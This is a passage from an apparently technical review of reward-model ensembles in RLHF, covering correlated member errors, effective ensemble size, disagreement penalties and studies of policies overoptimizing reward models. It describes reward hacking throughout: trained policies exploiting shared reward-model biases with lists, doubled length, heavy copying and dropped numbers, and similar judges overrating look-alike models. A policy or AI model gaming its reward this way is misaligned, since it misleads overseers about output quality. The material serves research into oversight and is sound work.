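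The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement add up to σ_c² + σ_u², the error variance of a single member. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement therefore has more error in its mean, so treating agreement as a sign of reliability would favor the worse ensemble. With five members that each have an error variance of 1, if all the error is member-specific, disagreement averages 0.8 and the mean has an error variance of 0.2. If 65 percent of the error variance is shared, disagreement averages only 0.28 and the error variance of the mean rises to 0.72.

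### What correlated members are worth

Let σ² now stand for one member's total error variance and r for the shared part of it, σ_c²/σ². This r is also the correlation between any two members' errors. The error variance of the mean becomes

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

For J independent members it would be σ²/J. The correlated members therefore average out as much error as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective ensemble size:

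J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples whose members resemble one another. As J grows, J_eff rises toward an upper limit of 1/r. With r = 0.65, five members are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.53.

The next table applies this to the earlier best-of-1,000 example, in which a single member reached an expected quality of 2.29 and a perfect scorer reached 3.24.

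| Error correlation r | Effective size of five members | Quality with five members | Quality with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.96 | 3.24 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.78 | 2.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.63 | 2.74 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

When the correlation between members' errors is r = 0.65, five members recover about 19 percent of what a single scorer loses to chance error, compared with about 70 percent for five members with independent errors. Adding more members with the same error correlation raises the 19 percent to 24 percent at most.

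The value of 0.65 is a rough estimate. Afrin and Shihab obtained it by fitting the equal-variance model to two reward models, using a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. In the same paper, an ensemble of four reward models from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Exploits of one member, of several and of all

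Variances describe ordinary responses, so exploits need separate treatment. An exploit is a response that earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring. In this invented example, the correct score is about 1 for the honest response and 0 for both exploits.

| | Honest response | Exploit of one member | Exploit of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
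| Mean | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| UWO, c = 0.5 | 0.98 | −6 | 2 |
| Minimum (WCO) | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |

The ensemble mean ranks both exploits above the honest response. UWO and WCO correctly rank the exploit that works on only one member last, but they then select the one that works on all five. A larger UWO coefficient wouldn't help, because the members' scores for the shared exploit have no variance to penalize.

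Penalties can even favour a shared exploit. Ordinary disagreement between members lowers the honest response's score by 0.02 under UWO and 0.3 under WCO, while the shared exploit loses nothing. If every member had given the exploit only 0.9, the mean would have ranked the honest response first, by 1.0 to 0.9, but the minimum used by WCO would have ranked the exploit first, by 0.9 to 0.7.

Many real flaws probably lie between these extremes and affect some members but not others. If a fraction p of the members overrate a response by E and the rest score it correctly, UWO with a coefficient of 0.5 changes its score by

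pE − 0.5 · p(1 − p)E²

The largest possible gain, over all sizes of E, is p / (2(1 − p)):

| Members that overrate the response | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain under UWO | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.0 | no limit |

In a five-member ensemble, the variance is the same whether one member or four overrate a response by the same amount. The penalty is therefore also the same, but the mean rises four times as much when four members overrate the response. Four members that overrate a bad response by 3 points produce the same pattern of scores as one member that underrates a good response by 3 points, with four scores 3 points above the fifth.

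### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer calculation might seem able to find the shared error in the scores, but Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Let e_j be member j's whole error, and let h be any function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the possible responses to each prompt. Now replace the quality q by q + h and each error e_j by e_j − h. Every score stays the same:

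(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Suppose every member gives an extra point to answers with bullet points. Bullet points may add nothing, in which case all the members overrate them, or they may make an answer a full point better, in which case the members are right. The scores for every response to every prompt are identical in both cases, so the means, the disagreement and anything else computed only from the scores are identical too. Adding members with the same preference does not help distinguish the two cases. Requiring h to average zero excludes only a constant for each prompt, which would not affect which response wins.

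Telling the two cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, takes the second approach by treating quality and shared biases as hidden variables and recovering them under assumptions about how they enter the scores. The accuracy of its results depends on those assumptions, which cannot be fully confirmed from the scores alone.

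An outside measure also has errors. Suppose it reports q + η, where η is noise with variance τ² that is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting this measure from the members' scores gives e_j − η, so the same noise appears in every member's estimated error. This raises the estimated error variance of the mean by τ² but leaves disagreement unchanged, just as a shared error would. Afrin and Shihab simulated four members whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 and whose mean had a true error variance of 0.625. When the outside measure had a noise variance of 1, the estimated error variance of the mean was 1.626. The same noise would raise the apparent correlation to 0.75 and lower the apparent effective size from 1.6 to 1.2.

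The distortion can also make the ensemble look better than it is. If the outside measure is a reward model that overrates bullet points as much as the members do, subtracting its scores removes that error from the estimate. So the correlation of 0.65, which Afrin and Shihab measured against another reward model, could be too high or too low.

Researchers can remove the noise by computing the members' errors against two outside measures and taking the covariance between the two sets of results. This works if the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In the simulation, it brought the estimate back to 0.623. Independence is a strong assumption for two language models, though. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures and found a rank correlation between their scores of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended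 prompts. Open-ended responses that one model rated highly tended to get low ratings from the other, so the models can't both have been good measures of quality on those prompts.

### A comparison of six rules on problems with known answers

Maths problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final answer. In Afrin and Shihab's main audit, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Five reward models scored the candidates. Three of them use the DeBERTa architecture, one uses Gemma and one uses Mistral. The researchers compared six ways of selecting an answer:

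- the single reward model that did best on separate calibration data
- the plain mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the members' standard deviation
- a weighted mean, with weights chosen to minimize error variance
- CARE

The final test used 120 held-out problems. With 32 candidates per problem, the plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 of them. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the weighted mean each did so for 13, CARE for 11 and the best single reward model for 9. No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the problems, so every rule failed to select a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

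Averaged over all choices of members, the mean of five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the winning score overstated the answer's merit. Every rule except the weighted mean did worse than the plain mean on this second measure. The audit therefore found a modest benefit from averaging and no detectable further benefit from penalizing disagreement.

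The audit could easily have missed a difference between the weighted rules and the plain mean. The interval for the weighted rules runs from 1.7 percentage points below the plain mean to 4.2 above it. Afrin and Shihab point out that the audit covers a single task and a single generator, and that the generator solved only 3 percent of items, which left few problems on which the rules could differ. The audit also used ordinary samples, not a policy trained to raise the score, so it may have contained few large exploits of single members, which are the errors a penalty is most useful against.

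The researchers also tried to use outside measurements to derive a guarantee about the selected answer. The two measures were exact answer checking and a held-out reward model, applied to 80 pairs of answers. The margin for estimation error was 0.61, much larger than the typical variance estimate of 0.017, so the resulting bounds were no tighter than the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

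### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors start with the annotators. If people tend to prefer the longer or more flattering of two answers, a reward model that predicts their choices will learn to reward length or flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists both among the biases that reward models pick up from human preference data. If most annotators share a preference, the ensemble members will all learn it even when each trains on separate data, which is not the case for random labelling mistakes.

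Training can also make these biases stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Some superficial features appeared at different rates in the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, so all four models could learn to treat them as signs of quality. The study altered these features in controlled pairs of responses and compared the models' choices with people's. The models often relied on the features more than people did.

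Developers also reuse a small number of public datasets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to text to which particular language models assign high probability, which would suggest a bias toward a familiar style. It found signs of this for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in widely used preference collections such as Chatbot Arena and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The data may not be the whole explanation, because some of the reward models were built from language models in the test and might have inherited a bias toward their style.

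Eisenstein and colleagues found that common pretraining is itself a source of shared error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) provides an extreme case, in which ten reward models share one network and each adds only a small output layer of about 2,000 parameters. Their scores still varied, but if the shared network fails to represent something that matters for quality, all ten scores miss it and their variance doesn't reveal the omission. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that disagreement in an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' error. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members' common base model.

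Other errors would remain even if the members had separate data and separate pretraining. A response may cite a document that none of the members can access, or describe an event that none of them has information about. Each member must then score the claim by how plausible it sounds, so a fluent falsehood can earn a high score from all of them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in language models used as judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they had each model grade other models' multiple-choice answers against its own, so a judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and some did so markedly for models from the same company.

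In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had language models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Adding another judge with the same gap in its knowledge would not solve this problem, but letting a judge look up the answer would.

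### How strongly models' errors coincide

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from language models that answer questions or compare responses, because researchers can check their outputs against known answers. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

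Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a statistic of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term matters because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions. Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers compared only models from different developers and found that question difficulty explained little of the trend. Their evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice questions.

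The error correlation r, which determines an ensemble's effective size, is different from both of these measures. Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges had an effective size of 2.18. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on about 94 percent.

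When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, against about 0.02 percent for independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective size to 1.93. Kohli counts a judge as wrong when it differs from the majority of the 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous items. Such ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the effective size was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed.

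Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, making the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of responses, the kind of data that reward models learn from. Five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, made ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

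| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective size | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven families | Sentence inference | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| The same 9 models | Preference pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 open-weight models, two prompts each | Preference pairs | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 frontier models | Preference pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

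The frontier judges can be the better panel despite their more correlated errors, because effective size measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, not how accurate the panel is. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, the effective size rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges alone. It is unclear why strong judges share so many errors. Adjusting for the pairs' difficulty left the correlation almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning is not an obvious cause either, since training three smaller models with it slightly lowered the correlation between their errors.

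These figures come from judges that choose between options, on responses that nobody had optimized against those judges. They make it likely that reward models also share a substantial part of their errors, but they don't give r for any particular ensemble. Members trained from one base model on one dataset have more in common than judges from seven companies, so their errors may well be more strongly correlated.

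An average correlation also doesn't show how often all members fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more models, no statistic that looks only at pairs can determine this. Take three members that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together on an eighth of responses. Now suppose that on each response either one member fails or all three do, and that these four possibilities are equally likely. The individual error rates and pairwise correlations are unchanged, but all three members fail together on a quarter of responses. They are also unchanged if either no member fails or exactly two do, again with four equally likely possibilities, but then all three never fail together.

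Chen also measured joint failure among 67 models on 330 competition maths problems. All of them were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems and has a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. The models never all missed the same multiple-choice science question, but when 79 of those questions required a written answer, all the models failed on 10 of them. Reward models score written answers, but these tests measured whether models could solve problems, not whether they would overrate wrong solutions.

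When an ensemble is used to select responses, rare errors shared by all members can matter more than the average correlation. Suppose five reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, except that all five overrate one response in a thousand by 10 points. This flaw adds only about 0.1 to each member's error variance. The correlation between members is 0.09 and the effective size is about 3.7, better than for any panel in the table. Yet a set of 1,000 draws has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such response, and best-of-n will then almost always select one. UWO and WCO would too, because the members disagree about these responses no more than about any others.

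## What happened when policies were trained against ensembles

Training a policy against an ensemble is a harder test than checking its members' errors on ordinary responses, because training can make a rare, overrated response common. The debate over how well ensembles prevent overoptimization still centers on two studies from late 2023. Coste and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement among members nearly eliminated it, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it but several exploits remained. Much of the difference probably arises because the preference labels came from a gold reward model in the first study and from people in the second.

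### An earlier negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates where they are wrong. They gave each copy of one pretrained language model a new, randomly initialized final layer, then fine-tuned it on a different random half of a set of people's choices between pairs of summaries.

To measure error exactly, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained the ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities, then ranked pairs of summaries by the ensemble's disagreement and by its actual error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 13 percent of the variation in error.

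The ensemble was no help in collecting data either. Gleave and Irving used it to choose which of 16 pairs to send for labelling, 4,096 times, and the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so its confidence that one summary was better roughly matched how often it was right. But the ensemble could not be used to identify which of its predictions were wrong.

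They suspected that the shared pretrained model was the problem, so they suggested pretraining several. However, they did not train a policy against the ensemble, and a weak correlation between disagreement and error on ordinary pairs doesn't rule out a useful penalty. A policy does the most damage by finding a few very large errors, and ensemble members may disagree strongly about those even if their disagreement is a poor predictor of other errors.

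### Gold labels and a single base model

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test on policies, using Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method with open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. The researchers ran the experiments both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels reversed.

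Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with n up to 12,500. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when a quarter were wrong. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization with either set of labels, but optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization when some labels were wrong. The clean-label result is weaker evidence for the penalties than it looks, because they had little overoptimization to prevent. Coste and colleagues report in an appendix that best-of-n overoptimization was hard to observe without label noise.

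Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it over 3,000 steps of PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then missed much of the achievable improvement. The researchers extended one set of noisy-label runs to 10,000 steps with the same small KL penalty, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

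If the members' scores are on a common scale, the minimum can overrate a response only when every member overrates it. WCO failed without a KL penalty, so all five members must have shared some of the errors that the policy exploited, even in the study more favourable to ensembles.

Coste and colleagues also report how often each ensemble's final answer beat the answer obtained with a single reward model, according to the gold model. These figures are for noisy labels and allow the comparison with the plain mean that a test of the penalty requires:

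| | Best-of-n, 7M reward models | Best-of-n, 1.3B reward models | PPO, 7M reward models | PPO, 1.3B reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| UWO, c = 0.5 | 61.3% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the benefit came from averaging the reward models, and the penalty added 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, and with the smallest reward models the mean was hardly better than a single model. The PPO figures vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model is used for comparison, so the exact gaps are uncertain. It makes sense that the penalty helped more in reinforcement learning, since an optimizer that searches for one member's errors should be able to raise the mean by exploiting them.

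The members' scores during training fit this account. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about two and a half times when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20 percent under UWO with a coefficient of 0.1. The penalty kept the policy to responses that the members scored similarly, but this doesn't show that those scores were accurate.

A few of the published sample answers suggest that policies trained against ensembles still sometimes made factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport was a major hub. The WCO and UWO answers were far more readable and all named the same airport, but they placed it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. A policy of this size invents facts even without optimization, so the reward may not have caused these errors. But small reward models that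 can't distinguish the correct distance from a wrong one won't necessarily disagree in their scores, and penalizing disagreement evidently did not remove such claims.

### Human labels and five pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues followed Gleave and Irving's suggestion to pretrain several networks. They trained five from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from five pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

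The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with their source. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned from judgments on whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data. The largest summarization models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences emerged when one model selected responses and others scored its choices. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. Scores from the same run therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate that scores from other runs did, and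 the full overestimate may be larger.

The researchers judged the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. When the largest reward models chose from 64 summaries, the selected summary beat one from the initial policy 90 percent of the time for ensembles of pretraining seeds and 87.3 percent for ensembles of fine-tuning seeds, both using the plain mean, compared with 85.3 percent for single models. For pretraining seeds, subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5 percent and taking the minimum gave 88.3 percent. Penalties slightly beat the mean only with the smaller summarization models, and at 770 million parameters only for fine-tuning seeds. Making the members more diverse therefore helped more than combining their scores more cautiously.

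Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and here the T5-XXL score sometimes fell while the proxy score rose. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty. This table gives the T5-XXL score at two strengths for small assistant reward models and medium-sized summarization ones:

| Reward | Assistant, 220M: KL penalty 0.05 | Assistant, 220M: KL penalty 0.025 | Summaries, 770M: KL penalty 0.03 | Summaries, 770M: KL penalty 0.01 |
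|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

On the assistant task, the single models lost 1.4 points when the KL penalty was halved. The mean of five fine-tuning seeds started higher but lost a similar amount, about 1.5 points, while the mean of five pretraining seeds lost only 0.5. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning seeds a little and hurt the pretraining seeds. With the medium-sized summarization models, the standard-deviation penalty turned a small decline into a small gain for the fine-tuning seeds, while the pretraining seeds improved with or without it. Where overoptimization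 was severe, whether the ensemble members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning mattered much more than the standard-deviation penalty.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Average scores can hide particular failures, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the trained policies' outputs differed from the preference data. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. Lists rose to about half of all outputs when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and also when it was trained against any one of three of the ensemble's five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied word for word from the post. In the news task, numbers largely disappeared from the summaries.

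All these ensembles had members from different pretraining runs, so the exploits survived the most diverse ensembles in the study. But the researchers trained the policies on the ensemble mean, so the exploits don't directly show a disagreement penalty failing. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a penalty would not have helped, because all the members scored the changes as improvements. The lists leave some room for doubt, since policies trained against two of the five members individually did not shift as far towards lists. If those two members scored lists correctly, WCO would have given the policy no credit for writing them. Subtracting the standard deviation would still have left some credit, because when three of five members overrate a response by the same amount E, the mean rises by 0.6E and the standard deviation by only 0.49E.

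Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the agreement among ensemble members to the outputs being far from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Annotators slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more of the source text, and each member learned these preferences. When the policy then produced summaries of lengths the members had no data for, they all extrapolated the same trend.

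An invented example shows how little the rule for combining scores may matter in this situation. Suppose each extra unit of length really improves a summary by one point, but only up to two units. The five members have learned that it adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points and apply this at any length. A summary with ten extra units then scores:

| Mean | UWO, c = 0.5 | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum | True benefit |
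|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 9.75 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The members disagree more as the summary gets longer, but their mean reward grows much faster than the penalty. Under the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, extra length increases the reward without limit. Under UWO, the reward eventually stops increasing because the variance grows with the square of the length, but this happens only at 200 units. If a single member had learned to ignore length, WCO would stop rewarding extra length immediately. Five members whose rewards rise with length at nearly the same rate offer little protection, however well they agree with annotators on summaries of normal length.

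### Why the conclusions differ

The labels are the most likely reason. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, one gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, so any bias it passed on to the proxies counted as quality. The remaining errors came mostly from limited data, reversed labels and the small size of the proxies, and some of those errors vary with the random seed. Human annotators' labels carry biases that every ensemble member can learn, and these count as errors when someone measures quality in another way.

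The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. T5-XXL was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles. Among the runs with medium-sized reward models, it gave its highest score, the 2.04 in the table, to the policy whose summaries had grown the most, to double the length. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the policies with PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. Its ratings still favored ensembles over single models, but in reinforcement learning they showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

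Coste and colleagues got better results even though all their ensemble members came from one pretrained network, which should have weakened the ensembles according to Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. Either the members' exploitable errors still differed enough to produce disagreement, or the gold model shared some of those errors, so its scores did not reflect them.

Length of training is harder to assess. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each KL penalty, for 20,000 steps. They point out that Coste and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence during a single run, so the policy may not yet have extracted all the reward available at a given divergence, and would then look safer than it is. The 10,000-step runs weaken this objection somewhat, because the gold score held up for more than three times the usual number of steps. Comparing the two teams' KL coefficients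 doesn't help, since a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

Neither team sorted its failures by whether an optimizer sought them and how many members shared them. The following classification is an interpretation of their results:

| | Specific to one or some members | Shared by all members |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Inflated scores when one model picks the best of 64 summaries; most of the best-of-n overoptimization against the mean with noisy labels | Invented distances to the airport in best-of-n answers |
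| Sought error | Repetitive answers from policies trained against one reward model; exploits that made members disagree more as PPO optimized the mean | Longer and more heavily copied summaries; missing numbers; overoptimization under WCO without a KL penalty |

Some cases are hard to classify. Lists probably belong with the shared, sought errors, but the two members that rewarded them less may not have made the error to the same degree. The falling scores on the assistant task fit between the columns, because using five pretraining seeds reduced the decline but using five fine-tuning seeds did not. The policy seems to have exploited errors that are common among models from one pretraining run and less common across runs. Best-of-12,500 also turns up responses so unusual that their errors are hard to attribute to chance, though nothing in the procedure searches for them.

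In both studies, ensembles worked well against the errors in the left-hand column. Their results differ mainly in how much of the damage came from errors in the right-hand column. Coste and colleagues' gold model could hide some of those errors, and their small KL penalty may have kept the policy away from others.

### Cheaper ensembles and later tests

Pretraining five networks is too expensive for most developers, and even five fine-tuned copies take five times as much computation as one to score a response. Later researchers looked for ensemble members that needed less computation, which again raised the problem of members being too similar to one another.

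In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a five-member ensemble using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. The ensemble had 1.25 percent as many trainable parameters as a full 7-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary LoRA members, disagreement rose quickly early in training and was then of little use, because it was about as high for good responses as for those from an overoptimized policy.

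They therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the members apart. It stacks the members' LoRA matrices into one large matrix and rewards a high value of

(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

Suppose each of five members has a matrix of rank r. If the members are identical, the stacked matrix also has rank r, and the ratio cannot exceed √r. If they all use different directions, the rank is 5r and the ratio can reach √(5r). With this term, disagreement rose steadily as the policy drifted from its starting point. However, members with different weights can still make the same errors. For example, all five can rely on different internal features and still give longer answers higher scores.

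Zhai and colleagues then compared the mean with a penalized reward on the summarization task, using a policy of 1.3 billion parameters, reward models of about 350 million and a gold model of 6 billion. Optimizing the mean led to marked overoptimization even with the diversified members. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization across four random seeds, with a lower final proxy score and a higher final gold score. This is one of the clearest results in favour of a penalty, because the same kind of ensemble failed without it. The researchers caution that a penalty may also steer the policy away from good responses on which the members disagree.

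They also trained a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters on human preferences. Training against the penalized ensemble again beat ordinary reinforcement learning against a single reward model. This comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because the ensemble also used five reward models instead of one. The model used for evaluation was also trained partly on the same preference dataset, so it could have shared the ensemble's biases.

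Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, went further and gave three ensemble members a shared network with separate final layers. They scored each response by the minimum of the three rewards and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against that score, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The shared network did about as well as three separate reward models, and both avoided the overoptimization that appeared with a single one. This could mean that sharing a network does no harm, or that separately fine-tuned copies of one base model were never very diverse, which would fit Eisenstein and colleagues' results. The experiment did not include the plain mean, so it can't show whether using the more conservative minimum mattered.

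Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that Gleave and Irving found such a weak link between ensemble disagreement and error because they studied only summarization. Zhai and colleagues' penalty succeeded on summaries, which makes that explanation less convincing, but they first had to make their ensemble members more diverse.

A more recent comparison points the other way. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, developed a reward model that trains several specialized sub-networks and then merges them into one. As baselines they trained ensembles of four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters on human preference labels and combined them by the mean, WCO and UWO. All the runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, following Coste and colleagues. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the resulting policies' answers with those of policies trained against two versions of the merged model. The versions are the same size, but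 during training each token passed through four of the seven specialized sub-networks in one version and through six in the other:

| Ensemble used as the opponent | Merged model, four sub-networks active in training: wins – losses | Merged model, six sub-networks active in training: wins – losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8% – 17.1% | 22.0% – 17.6% |
| UWO | 16.5% – 9.6% | 23.9% – 13.7% |
| WCO | 27.0% – 9.6% | 28.3% – 11.5% |

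The remaining comparisons were ties. The mean was the strongest opponent for both versions and WCO the weakest, which is the reverse of what Coste and colleagues' work would predict. The evidence is indirect because the judge did not compare the ensembles with one another. The reward models were also poor. On another set of human comparisons about helpfulness, a single model of this type was right only 44.6 percent of the time, and the mean of four was right 55 percent.

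Four studies allow a comparison between the penalty and the mean in reinforcement learning, and their results divide by the source of the labels. The penalty clearly beat the mean when a gold model supplied the labels, as in Coste and colleagues' work and Zhai and colleagues' summarization runs. It did not reliably do better with human labels, which were used in Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant and Reddit tasks and in Fu and Xue's runs. Biases that all ensemble members learn from human annotators would explain this difference, because disagreement between members would then reveal less of the exploitable error. The form of the penalty doesn't explain it, since Zhai and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both subtracted the standard deviation.

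This evidence comes from only four studies, which differ in their tasks, judges and reward-model quality. The experiments are also small by current standards. In the runs that compared an uncertainty penalty with the ensemble mean, the largest policy of stated size had 1.4 billion parameters.

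## Optimizers trained to find reward-model errors

A policy trained for high reward finds errors in the reward model only as a by-product. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which deliberately looks for these errors by training a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Disagreement between reward models was a much better guide to quality on these attack responses than on ordinary ones, which complicates the view that ensembles cope with noise but not with adversaries.

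### Rewarding a policy for finding errors

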